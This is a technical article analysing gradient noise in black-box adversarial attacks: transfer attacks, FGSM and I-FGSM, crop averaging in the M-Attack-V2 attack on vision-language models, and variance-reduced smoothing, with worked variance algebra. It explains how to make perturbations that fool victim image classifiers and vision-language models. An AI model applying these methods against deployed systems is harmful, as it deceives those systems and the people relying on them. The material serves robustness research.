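# Gradient noise and denoising in black-box adversarial attacks

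## Black-box attacks and the sources of gradient noise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The input is usually a photograph. The altered copy looks the same as the original to a person, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the copy. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label, and for every network and every image they tested, they found one that is hard to see.

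Random changes do much less harm than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that the digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly. Far smaller adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero. The harm depends on the direction of the change, and the attacker has to find that direction.

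A classifier's loss, $J(x, y)$, measures how far the model's output for an image $x$ is from the correct label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, and an attack with this access is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights of the model under attack, called the victim model, and so cannot compute its gradient.

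Attackers can get around this in two ways. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on a surrogate model whose weights are available, then applies it unchanged to the victim model. This can work because some adversarial examples made for one model also fool another. In one test by Szegedy and colleagues, digits altered to mislead one small network produced a 20.3% error rate in another, while larger random noise produced no errors in that second network. In a query attack, the attacker sends the victim model many inputs and estimates its gradient from the outputs, which may be a full set of class probabilities, a few top scores or only a label.

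Papers differ on which of these they call "black-box". *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines black-box access as the ability to send queries, while *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having no queries. The broad sense, which covers both, is also the one that Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks.

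### Aims, budget and success rate

Targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen wrong output, are much harder to transfer between models than untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong output. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured both on five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Untargeted images computed on a single surrogate misled the other models between 61% and 95% of the time. Targeted images computed the same way always received the chosen label from the surrogate, but received it from the other models at most 4% of the time.

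The perturbation budget, epsilon, limits how far the attacker may change the image. It usually caps the change to each pixel value, which is called a max-norm limit. A common choice is 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, stopped at 16 because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. A success rate is hard to interpret without its budget, because a large enough change would make the image unrecognizable to people too.

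The attack success rate is the share of altered images on which the victim gives the output the attacker wants. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a "fooling rate", the share of images misleading the surrogate that also mislead the victim. Suppose 500 of 1,000 altered images mislead the surrogate. If 250 of those also mislead the victim, and 50 others mislead only the victim, the attack success rate is 30% and the fooling rate is 50%. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking which images each rate includes in its denominator.

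### One gradient step, or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the gradient once:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. Every pixel value then moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.

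For a linear model, this is the most damaging change the budget allows. Suppose the model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. If each input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs even when $\epsilon$ stays fixed. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so even a small $\epsilon$ can shift the output a lot.

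Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave in a nearly linear way, but later evidence has weakened this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an image to its FGSM copy and found that the two images lie on different linear pieces of the network's function. The network was also less linear along that line than along a random one. FGSM still produces adversarial examples, but the gradient at the starting image does not reliably predict the loss after a full-budget step.

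An obvious remedy is to take small steps and compute the gradient afresh after each. Kurakin and colleagues proposed this iterative form, now usually written I-FGSM:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $\alpha$ is the step size, and clipping moves any pixel value outside the budget, or outside the range from 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value. In a targeted attack, the loss is computed for the chosen label, and the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it to reduce this loss.

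If a pixel has a value of 120 and the budget is 16, its final value can be anywhere from 104 to 136. If its entry in the gradient is +0.003, FGSM moves it to 136 in one step, while the first step of I-FGSM, with a step size of 6, moves it to 126. If the gradient's sign stays positive for two more steps, I-FGSM moves the pixel to 132 and then to 138, which clipping reduces to 136. If the sign then turns negative, the next step moves the pixel back to 130.

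The size of the entry did not affect the step, so an entry of +3 would have moved the pixel as far as +0.003 did. This makes both methods sensitive to small errors. For example, an error of −0.004 turns +0.003 into −0.001, and the pixel takes a full step in the wrong direction.

### Matching features instead of labels

A vision-language model takes an image together with text and answers in text. It has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker needs another quantity to push up or down. The standard choice uses an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a vector of numbers. The attacker picks a target image and alters the source image until the encoder gives the two similar vectors. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, write the objective as

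$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{CS}(f(x + \delta), f(x_{tar})) \quad \text{with every entry of } \delta \text{ at most } \epsilon \text{ in size}$$

where $f$ is the surrogate encoder, $\delta$ is the change to the source image and $f(x_{tar})$ is the reference embedding, the feature vector of the target image. CS is cosine similarity: the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The attacker follows the gradient of this similarity and keeps within the budget as before. The hope is that the victim's own encoder also places the altered image near the target, so that the victim describes the target.

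An attack can match the adversarial image to the features of either a target image or a target sentence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) compared the two and found that matching to text scored higher on surrogate models, while matching to an image scored higher on victim models. Later attacks adopted image-to-image matching.

Success is also harder to define here than for a classifier. Zhao and colleagues use a language model to judge whether the victim's response conveys the meaning of the target image, and report keyword matches as a second measure. Their judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also one of the victim models. They acknowledge that both measures are approximations.

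### A gradient as a mean plus a residual

Their attack, M-Attack-V2, builds on an earlier one, M-Attack, which matches a random crop of the source image to a random crop of the target image at each step. A different crop would have given a different gradient. Zhao and colleagues describe the variation with a simple model:

$$g_T = \mu + \xi_T$$

Here $g_T$ is the gradient from crop $T$, $\mu$ is the mean gradient over all the crops the attacker could have drawn, and $\xi_T$ is the residual specific to crop $T$. Suppose there are only three possible crops, all equally likely, and their gradients at one pixel are +5, −1 and +2. The mean is +2 and the residuals are +3, −3 and 0. An attacker who draws the second crop moves the pixel down, although the mean gradient would move it up.

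The residual is gradient noise, and gradient denoising is any step that reduces it before the update. The same decomposition applies beyond crops, but $\mu$ depends on what the attacker varies. If the attacker varies the crop, $\mu$ is the direction that crops share. If the attacker adds small random shifts to the pixel values, $\mu$ is the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss. If the surrogate varies, $\mu$ is an average over models. Calling a gradient noisy therefore means little without saying what varies. For a fixed image and model, repeated backward passes through an ordinary classifier give the same gradient, but that gradient may differ a great deal from the gradient at a neighbouring image.

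The definition of $\mu$ does not involve the victim model. The gap between $\mu$ and the direction that would mislead the victim is bias, and estimating $\mu$ perfectly does not reduce it.

Gradient noise in black-box attacks has five main sources:

- A jagged loss surface. The gradient can change sharply between images that differ by an amount no viewer would notice. Wu and colleagues blame these "shattered gradients", a term they take from earlier work on network training, for part of the failure to transfer.
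- Random views. Many encoders are vision transformers, which cut an image into a fixed grid of patches, so a small shift changes the contents of every patch. With the target held fixed, Zhao and colleagues found that gradients from two crops had a cosine similarity below 0.1 even when the crops overlapped by 60%.
- A moving target reference. Cropping the target image changes the reference embedding, so the attacker pursues a slightly different goal at each step.
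- The choice of surrogate. Liu and colleagues found the gradients of different ImageNet models almost at right angles to one another, although the boundaries between the regions those models label correctly and incorrectly lined up well. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) likewise found that different networks usually yield perturbations with different noise, and that features a person can recognise emerge from their average.
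- Finite queries. A query attack of the kind Ilyas and colleagues developed probes the victim at randomly chosen points near the image, and another set of points would yield another estimate.

M-Attack combines random views with a moving reference, and the similarity between successive gradients is close to zero. This similarity was already below 0.1 with the target fixed, so cropping the source alone accounts for most of the disagreement.

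### Three meanings of stability

Papers on denoising often claim that a method makes an attack more stable. "More stable" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Stability can mean that the update direction changes little from one step to the next. Researchers usually measure this by the cosine similarity of successive gradients or updates. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, report a higher similarity when each update also draws on earlier gradients. M-Attack-V2 raises the similarity from near zero to about 0.2. Successive gradients are then still about 78 degrees apart, but 0.2 is well above chance, because two random directions in a space of 150,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.003 in magnitude. An attack could fail to transfer even if its gradients agreed perfectly, because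 every step could share the same bias.

Stability can also mean that the surrogate loss has converged, so further steps no longer improve the attacker's objective. This is easy to achieve but is weak evidence that the attack will fool the victim. In tests by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM misled the surrogate that supplied its gradients on 99.6% of images, but the same images misled a second convolutional network 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer 7.5% of the time.

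In the remaining sense, an attack is stable if its success rate on the victim does not fall as the attacker takes more steps. I-FGSM was not stable in this sense in Dong and colleagues' experiments, where extra steps lowered success on victims while success on the surrogate stayed near 100%. Zhao and colleagues also call a success rate stable when it holds up with fewer steps, which is a different property. In their comparison on three victim models, M-Attack does notably worse with only 100 or 200 steps, while M-Attack-V2 does better after 100 steps than M-Attack does after 500. They attribute this result to a more coherent path, which is stability in the first sense. They may well be right, but M-Attack-V2 also changes how the attack treats the target image, and comparing step counts cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

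## What averaging can and cannot remove

The simplest way to reduce gradient noise is to compute several gradients and follow their average. In the earlier example, three equally likely crops gave gradients of +5, −1 and +2 at one pixel. An attacker who draws one crop moves that pixel the wrong way one time in three. Averaging the gradients from two independent draws reduces this to one time in nine, because the average is negative only if both draws give −1.

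Averaging gradients helps less when they share some of their noise, and it does not reduce bias. Simple algebra gives the size of both limits.

### The variance of an average

Suppose the attacker averages $K$ gradients, each the sum of the mean gradient $\mu$ and its own residual:

$$\hat g_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k = \mu + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\xi_k$$

The mean gradient comes through unchanged. To measure the noise, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single gradient. This is the average squared length of its residual, $E\|\xi_k\|^2$, where $E$ stands for the average over all possible draws. The variance of $\hat g_K$ is then

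$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_K) = E\|\hat g_K - \mu\|^2 = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{l} E[\xi_k\cdot\xi_l]$$

The double sum has $K^2$ terms. $K$ of them are dot products of a residual with itself, and each contributes $\sigma^2$. The other $K(K-1)$ are dot products of two different residuals, and they contribute zero if the draws are independent, because each residual averages to zero regardless of the other. The sum is then $K\sigma^2$, and dividing by $K^2$ gives $\sigma^2/K$. Averaging 10 gradients therefore reduces the variance to 10% of its original value, and averaging 100 reduces it to 1%. The typical length of the noise is the square root of the variance, so it falls only to 32% and 10%.

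Residuals may also be related. Let $\rho$ be their correlation, $E[\xi_k\cdot\xi_l]/\sigma^2$ for two different draws. Each cross term now contributes $\rho\sigma^2$, and the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_K) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

As $K$ grows, the variance of the average approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ instead of zero. With $\rho = 0.2$, averaging any number of gradients leaves at least a fifth of the variance of a single gradient.

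### What the correlation term measures

Theorem 1 of the M-Attack-V2 paper has the same expression as an upper bound. Zhao and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\right) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the residuals of different crops. They interpret $\sigma^2/K$ as noise specific to each crop, which averaging suppresses. They interpret the correlation term as the part that survives because the crops share a common direction, and they conclude that adding crops preserves the directions that many crops support.

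The conclusion is right, but the correlation term is not the reason for it. A direction that all crops share is part of $\mu$, so it does not contribute to the variance, which measures distance from $\mu$. The correlation term measures error that the $K$ crops share within one step but that differs between steps. When $\bar\rho$ is larger, the average is typically further from $\mu$. Suppose the mean gradient at a pixel is +2, and in one step all ten crops have a residual of −3. Their average is then −1, which moves the pixel the wrong way even though the crops agree perfectly.

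Zhao and colleagues' interpretation would suit the gradients themselves, before anyone subtracts the mean. For two different crops,

$$E[g_k\cdot g_l] = \|\mu\|^2 + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

When the residuals are independent, $\rho$ is zero and all the agreement between raw gradients comes from the signal. The formula favours crops whose residuals are uncorrelated or tend to cancel, whereas an attacker who mistook $\rho$ for signal would look for crops with correlated residuals.

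The proof also has a gap. Zhao and colleagues define the correlation of two residuals as the cosine of the angle between them, average that cosine over draws, and then multiply by the typical lengths of the residuals. They cite the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for this step, but it does not justify the step, because the cosine may depend on the lengths. Suppose a pair of residuals at one pixel is equally likely to be (+2, +2), (−2, −2), (+1, −1) or (−1, +1). Each residual has a variance of 2.5. The cosine is +1 and −1 equally often, so $\bar\rho$ is 0 and the theorem gives a variance of at most 1.25 for the average. The averages are +2, −2, 0 and 0, so their variance is 2, which exceeds the bound because only the smaller residuals cancel.

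The problem disappears if $\rho$ is the average dot product over all pairs, divided by $\sigma^2$, as in the derivation above. In this example $\rho$ is then 0.6, and the formula gives exactly 2. With this definition, the inequality becomes an equality for any set of crops with equal variances.

### Noise that all the crops share

Overlap between crops does not produce this kind of correlation. If the attacker fixes the target and draws each crop independently, $\rho$ is exactly zero, even though some pairs of crops overlap heavily and have similar gradients. The dot products of the residuals are positive for some pairs and negative for others, and they average to zero over all possible pairs.

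A random target does produce it. In M-Attack-V2, the attacker randomly transforms the target image and a few related images once per step, then matches all $K$ source crops to the resulting reference embeddings. An unlucky transformation therefore affects every crop in that step. Let $y$ be the target draw and $m(y)$ the mean gradient over all crops for that draw. Each residual then has two parts:

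$$\xi_k = \big[g_k - m(y)\big] + \big[m(y) - \mu\big]$$

The part in the left bracket depends on the crop and averages out. The part in the right bracket is the same for all $K$ crops, so averaging them returns it unchanged. The variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_K) = \frac{V_{crop}}{K} + V_{target}$$

where $V_{crop}$ is the variance due to the crop once the target is fixed, and $V_{target}$ is the variance of $m(y)$. The correlation $\rho$ is simply the target's share of the total, $V_{target}/(V_{crop}+V_{target})$.

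Suppose the crop accounts for 0.8 of a total variance of 1 and the target for 0.2. Averaging over ten crops with the same target leaves a variance of 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28. Averaging over a hundred leaves 0.208, so ten times the computation removes only another 0.072. If the attacker instead drew a new target for every crop, both parts would shrink, leaving a total variance of 0.1 with ten crops and 0.01 with a hundred. Other remedies make the target vary less.

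Zhao and colleagues tested several values of $K$. Between 5 and 40 crops, the attack success rate rose from 62% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol, while GPT-6 Luna showed no consistent trend. A floor on the variance would produce small gains like these from eight times as many crops, but the gains are weak evidence of a floor. They amount to eight and ten images out of the 100 image pairs in the standard protocol, and success can level off for reasons unrelated to noise.

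### How closely two estimates agree

The variance formula also predicts the cosine similarity between successive gradients. Take two independent estimates of the same $\mu$, each an average of $K$ gradients with independent residuals. Their dot product averages $\|\mu\|^2$, because the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other. The squared length of each averages $\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2/K$. In a space with many dimensions these quantities usually stay close to their averages, so the cosine is about

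$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2/K} = \frac{r}{r + 1/K}, \qquad r = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $r$ is the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one gradient. If $r$ is 0.02, the cosine between two single gradients is about 0.02, and the cosine between two averages of ten gradients is about 0.17. When all the crops in a step share one target draw, the variance in the denominator is $V_{crop}/K + V_{target}$, so averaging raises the cosine much less. The table compares the two cases when the total variance of one gradient is 1 and the target draw contributes 0.2 of it.

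| Crops per step | Variance left, new target for each crop | Cosine | Variance left, one shared target | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.208 | 0.09 |

M-Attack-V2, which averages ten crops, reached a similarity of about 0.2. An $r$ of 0.025 would give a similarity of 0.024 for one crop and 0.2 for ten, so averaging crops could explain the whole rise over M-Attack if the target added little noise. If the target added as much noise as in the table, averaging crops could not raise the similarity to 0.2. We can't tell from this measurement which is true, because M-Attack-V2 also changes how the target is treated and which surrogate models are used.

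Each estimate is better aligned with $\mu$ than a low cosine between two estimates suggests, because the cosine between an estimate and $\mu$ is roughly the square root of the cosine between two estimates. At $r = 0.02$, the cosine with $\mu$ is 0.14 for a single gradient and 0.41 for an average of ten.

The same ratio determines how much averaging helps in neural network training, where the noise comes from the random choice of training examples. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) defines a "gradient noise scale" which, in its simple form, is $1/r$. If $r$ is 0.02, the noise scale is 50, and an average of 50 gradients contains as much squared noise as squared signal. The paper shows that the best possible progress from one step is a fraction $1/(1 + \text{noise scale}/K)$ of what a noiseless gradient would allow, which equals $r/(r+1/K)$. Doubling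 $K$ therefore nearly doubles the progress per step when $K$ is well below the noise scale, but adds little when $K$ is well above it. Across eight training tasks, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude.

For attacks, this is only a rough guide to how many crops are worth computing, because the derivation assumes steps proportional to the gradient, and many attacks use only the gradient's signs.

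### Why taking signs magnifies noise

Suppose one pixel value has a mean gradient of 10, 99 others have a mean gradient of 0.1, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker moved every value in proportion to its noisy gradient, the strong value would move about ten times as far as a typical weak one. If the attacker used only the sign of each gradient, all 100 values would move equally far, even though the signs of the 99 weak ones are close to random.

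*signSGD* (Bernstein, Wang and colleagues, 2018) analysed the same operation as a way of training networks. It proved that the chance of a wrong sign at coordinate $i$ is at most $\sigma_i/|\mu_i|$, where $\mu_i$ is the mean gradient and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of the noise. This bound holds for noise of any shape, but it is uninformative for a weak coordinate, because a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 gives an upper limit of 10 on a probability. If the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the paper's sharper bound guarantees that the sign is correct at least 53% of the time for one gradient at this ratio, 59% for an average of ten and 79% for an average of a hundred.

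For Gaussian noise there is an exact formula, which Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, give for a single stochastic gradient. Averaging $K$ independent gradients divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt K$, so the formula becomes

$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{K}\,\frac{|\mu_i|}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. At a ratio of 0.1, the sign is correct 54% of the time for $K = 1$, 62% for $K = 10$ and 84% for $K = 100$. Only the ratio matters, as *ZEMA* (2026), a paper on sign-based training, also points out. A tiny gradient has a reliable sign if its noise is tinier still.

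The cost of these errors follows from a step in Bernstein and colleagues' proof. To a first approximation, one sign step of size $\alpha$ changes the loss in the attacker's favour by an average of

$$\alpha\sum_i |\mu_i|\,(2p_i - 1)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that sign $i$ is correct. For the 100 pixel values above, a noiseless gradient would gain $19.9\alpha$: 10 from the strong value and 9.9 from the weak ones together. A single noisy gradient gains $10.8\alpha$, so it loses nearly everything that the weak values could have contributed. Averaging ten gradients raises the gain to $12.5\alpha$ and averaging a hundred raises it to $16.8\alpha$.

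Bernstein and colleagues argue that wrong signs matter little where the gradient is small. This is true of any one coordinate, where a mistake reduces the gain by only $2\alpha|\mu_i|$, but an image has many weak coordinates, and in the example they account for half of the available gain. The general guarantee in their paper also assumes that each step averages as many gradients as there are steps in the run, whereas M-Attack-V2 takes 300 steps by default and averages ten crops at each.

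Using only the gradient's sign does help when a few coordinates are extremely noisy. In a toy problem with 100 coordinates, Bernstein and colleagues added heavy noise to one coordinate, and the sign method converged faster than ordinary gradient descent because no update could move that coordinate by more than the step size. Balles and Hennig interpret Adam, the optimizer in M-Attack-V2, as a sign step that shrinks wherever the gradient is noisy compared with its mean. If the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, an ideal version of this rule would cut the step to about a tenth of its full size.

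The attacker should also average gradients before taking signs. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a gradient entry that is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. Its mean is +4.1, but nine draws in ten are negative, so a majority vote over the signs is more likely to be wrong as the number of draws grows. The average of 30 draws is positive 96% of the time. *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise in Non-Convex Optimization* (2025) also notes that voting does not reduce error for arbitrary noise, and names symmetric noise with a single peak as a case where it does. Such noise is common in training. Bernstein and colleagues plotted it for a few randomly chosen parameters and found it roughly symmetric, and close to Gaussian for batches of 256 ImageNet pictures. The noise in an average of ten crops may fit this pattern less well, since Zhao and colleagues describe the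 gradients of vision transformers as spiky, so the percentages from the Gaussian formula are only estimates.

### Squared bias plus variance

Everything so far concerns the distance from $\mu$, the mean gradient on the surrogate. The attacker cares about the victim. Let $v$ be the victim's gradient at the same image, rescaled to the length of $\mu$ because gradients from different models can differ greatly in size. The error of the attacker's estimate splits in two:

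$$\hat g_K - v = (\mu - v) + (\hat g_K - \mu)$$

Squaring and averaging would normally leave a cross term, $2(\mu - v)\cdot E[\hat g_K - \mu]$. This is zero, because $\hat g_K$ equals $\mu$ on average. The result is

$$E\|\hat g_K - v\|^2 = \|\mu - v\|^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat g_K)$$

The first term on the right, the squared bias, does not depend on $K$. If the squared bias is 0.5 in the example with a shared target, the total error is 1.5 with one crop, 0.78 with ten and 0.708 with a hundred, and no number of crops can bring it below 0.7.

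Bias limits how closely averaging can align the gradient estimate with $v$. If the noise is unrelated to $v$, the cosine between $\hat g_K$ and $v$ is about the cosine between $\mu$ and $v$ times $\sqrt{r/(r+1/K)}$. Suppose the cosine between $\mu$ and $v$ is 0.3 and $r$ is 0.02. A single gradient then has a cosine of 0.04 with the victim's gradient, an average of ten has 0.12, and unlimited averaging reaches 0.3. Nearly perpendicular gradients from two models are therefore hard to interpret, because noise alone can make them so even when their means moderately agree.

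Results from Wu and colleagues indicate roughly how much bias matters. They altered photographs using five gradient-sign steps computed on a surrogate, a 13-layer VGG network. The altered images misled a 16-layer VGG network 90.7% of the time, but misled a DenseNet, which has a different architecture, only 15.9% of the time. Noise in the surrogate's gradients cannot explain this difference, because the attack was the same for both victims. The DenseNet was also not much harder to mislead in general, since images computed on a ResNet misled the two victims at similar rates, 51.7% and 49.2%. Most of the difference must come from how well the surrogate's gradients suited each victim.

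In the opposite direction, from the DenseNet to the 13-layer VGG network, the success rate was 58.7%. Wu and colleagues point out that similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the difference alone. The variance term could help explain it, because each surrogate has its own amount of noise. Noisier gradients in the VGG network would be consistent with this difference, but the success rates alone do not establish that.

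Some methods reduce variance by accepting bias. Balles and Hennig illustrate this with a true gradient of (2, 1) and noise with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. Their rule multiplies each coordinate by $\mu_i^2/(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2)$, which shrinks the average estimate to (1.6, 0.31). This shifts the average estimate's direction somewhat and adds a squared bias of 0.64, but it reduces the variance from 3.25 to 0.85, so the total squared error falls from 3.25 to 1.49.

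A similar trade, accepting a less exact gradient to lower its variance, has worked in an actual attack. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, attacked classifiers that randomly transform each image before labelling it. They had full access to the victim, so their gradients had no surrogate bias, but the random transformations made the gradients noisy. Scaling down the gradient through certain blocks of the network made it inexact, but it also lowered the variance and strengthened the attack at every setting they tried. Across the methods they compared, lower variance generally went with stronger attacks. Variance may not be the only cause, because some of the loss functions also matched the classifier's decision rule better than others.

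By this measure, a denoising method helps if it lowers the sum of squared bias and variance. Averaging over more crops lowers only the part of the variance that the crops do not share. Smoothing the loss or changing the surrogate also changes $\mu$, which may move it closer to the victim's gradient or further away. Only a comparison of results on the victim can show which happened, and it must change one part of the attack while keeping the surrogate, budget and number of steps the same.

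## Averaging gradients over nearby images

Even without random crops, the surrogate's gradient is noisy because it can change sharply between two images that look identical. One remedy is to compute the gradient at many images close to the current one and follow the average. Several attacks do this, but they differ in which nearby images they use and how they combine the gradients.

### Shattered gradients

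Most image classifiers consist largely of rectifiers, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. While the same units stay active, each class score is a linear function of the image, with a constant gradient. When a small change to the image switches a unit on or off, the gradient changes abruptly.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the gradient varies between nearby inputs as networks get deeper. They built networks that turn one number into another, with 200 rectifiers per layer, and plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input barely helped predict the gradient at the next.

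The gradient is a sum over all paths through active units. For two typical inputs, half of the units active for one are also active for the other, so the share of common paths halves with every layer. The correlation between the two gradients therefore halves too, and ten layers reduce it to about 0.001. It falls much more slowly in residual networks, where connections skip layers. For a 100-layer residual network, the theory gives a correlation between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on how the network scales its layers.

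This analysis covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) provide evidence from a trained classifier in *SmoothGrad*, which aimed to produce clearer maps of the pixels that influence a classification. They moved in a straight line from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy that looked the same. The classifier labelled every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel fluctuated strongly. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies gave cleaner maps, with little visible improvement beyond 50 copies. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the averaging may work for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

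### The variance-reduced attack

Wu and colleagues applied the same averaging to transfer attacks. They reasoned that two accurate classifiers must divide the space of images in broadly similar ways, so their losses should rise in similar directions at a coarse scale. The fine-scale variations in each loss are specific to one model, so following the surrogate's variations doesn't help an attacker fool the victim model.

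Each step of their attack has four parts:

1. Make $m$ copies of the current image and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $w$ to every pixel value.
2. Compute the surrogate's gradient at each copy.
3. Average the $m$ gradients.
4. Take an I-FGSM step, using this average in place of the single gradient.

In symbols, with $u_i$ for the noise in copy $i$,

$$G_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x J(x_t + u_i, y)$$

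This attack climbs a different loss from the original one. Define the smoothed loss as the average loss over noisy copies, $J_w(x) = E[J(x+u, y)]$. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

$$\nabla J_w(x) = E[\nabla_x J(x+u, y)]$$

and $G_t$ is an estimate of this quantity. The draws are independent, so the variance of the estimate falls as $1/m$ with no floor. The mean gradient $\mu$ is now the gradient of the smoothed loss.

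A simple example is the one-input loss $J(x) = x + \sin(3x)$, a steady upward slope with ripples. Its gradient, $1 + 3\cos(3x)$, ranges from −2 to 4 and has the wrong sign at 39% of points. Gaussian smoothing of width $w$ multiplies a ripple $\sin(kx)$ by $e^{-k^2w^2/2}$. With $w = 1$ and $k = 3$, this factor is 0.011, so the smoothed gradient stays between 0.97 and 1.03 and is always positive.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea by measuring the cosine similarity between the surrogate's averaged gradient and the victim's ordinary gradient, for two pairs of models and 5,000 ImageNet images. The similarity rose steadily with the number of copies. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) gives some support for using this measure. In its tests on handwritten eights and nines, the better a surrogate's gradients aligned with the victim's, the more closely the resulting changes resembled those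 computed on the victim. Alignment is only a relative measure, because transfer also depends on the size of the victim's gradients.

They also split one surrogate gradient, for a photograph of a table lamp, into its averaged direction and the remainder at right angles to it. A small change along either one made the surrogate, a ResNet, mislabel the photograph. A small change in the averaged direction also made the victim, a DenseNet, mislabel it, but even a large change along the remainder did not. The remainder is a real weakness of the surrogate, and is noise only for an attacker who wants to attack another model. This is a single photograph, but it illustrates why an attack can succeed completely on its surrogate and then fail to transfer.

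### Success rates and the number of steps

For the main comparison, Wu and colleagues randomly chose 5,000 ImageNet photographs that every model in the test classified correctly. They allowed each attack 100 gradient computations per image. The ordinary iterative attack used them for 100 steps, and the variance-reduced attack used them for five steps with 20 noisy copies each. With a DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and a ResNet-152 as the victim, the ordinary attack succeeded 50.1% of the time and the variance-reduced attack 80.6%. With the two models swapped, the rates were 52.5% and 81.3%.

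Because the attacks were given equal computation, they took different numbers of steps, and Dong and colleagues found that extra steps can hurt transfer. The 100-step attack might therefore have been an unfairly weak baseline. Another experiment in the same paper used an ordinary attack with five steps, and two pairs of models appear in both experiments. The images may differ, since each experiment used a new random sample.

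| Surrogate and victim | Ordinary, 5 steps | Ordinary, 100 steps | Averaged, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to 13-layer VGG | 58.7% | 62.2% | 82.2% |
| 13-layer VGG to DenseNet-121 | 15.9% | 24.1% | 49.2% |

The 100-step baseline was the stronger of the two ordinary attacks, so the number of steps does not explain the gain. Averaging also helped when both attacks took a single full-budget step. It raised the success rate from 34.4% to 66.7% for attacks transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152, although the averaged attack used 20 gradients for that step and FGSM used one.

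These figures also test the earlier suggestion that the gap between the two directions comes from noisier gradients in the VGG network. The theory of shattering predicts such noise because a VGG network has no skip connections. If this noise were the main cause, averaging should have closed most of the gap, but it narrowed it only from 38 percentage points to 33. Averaging over twenty copies does not remove all the noise, but the small change suggests that most of the gap has another cause.

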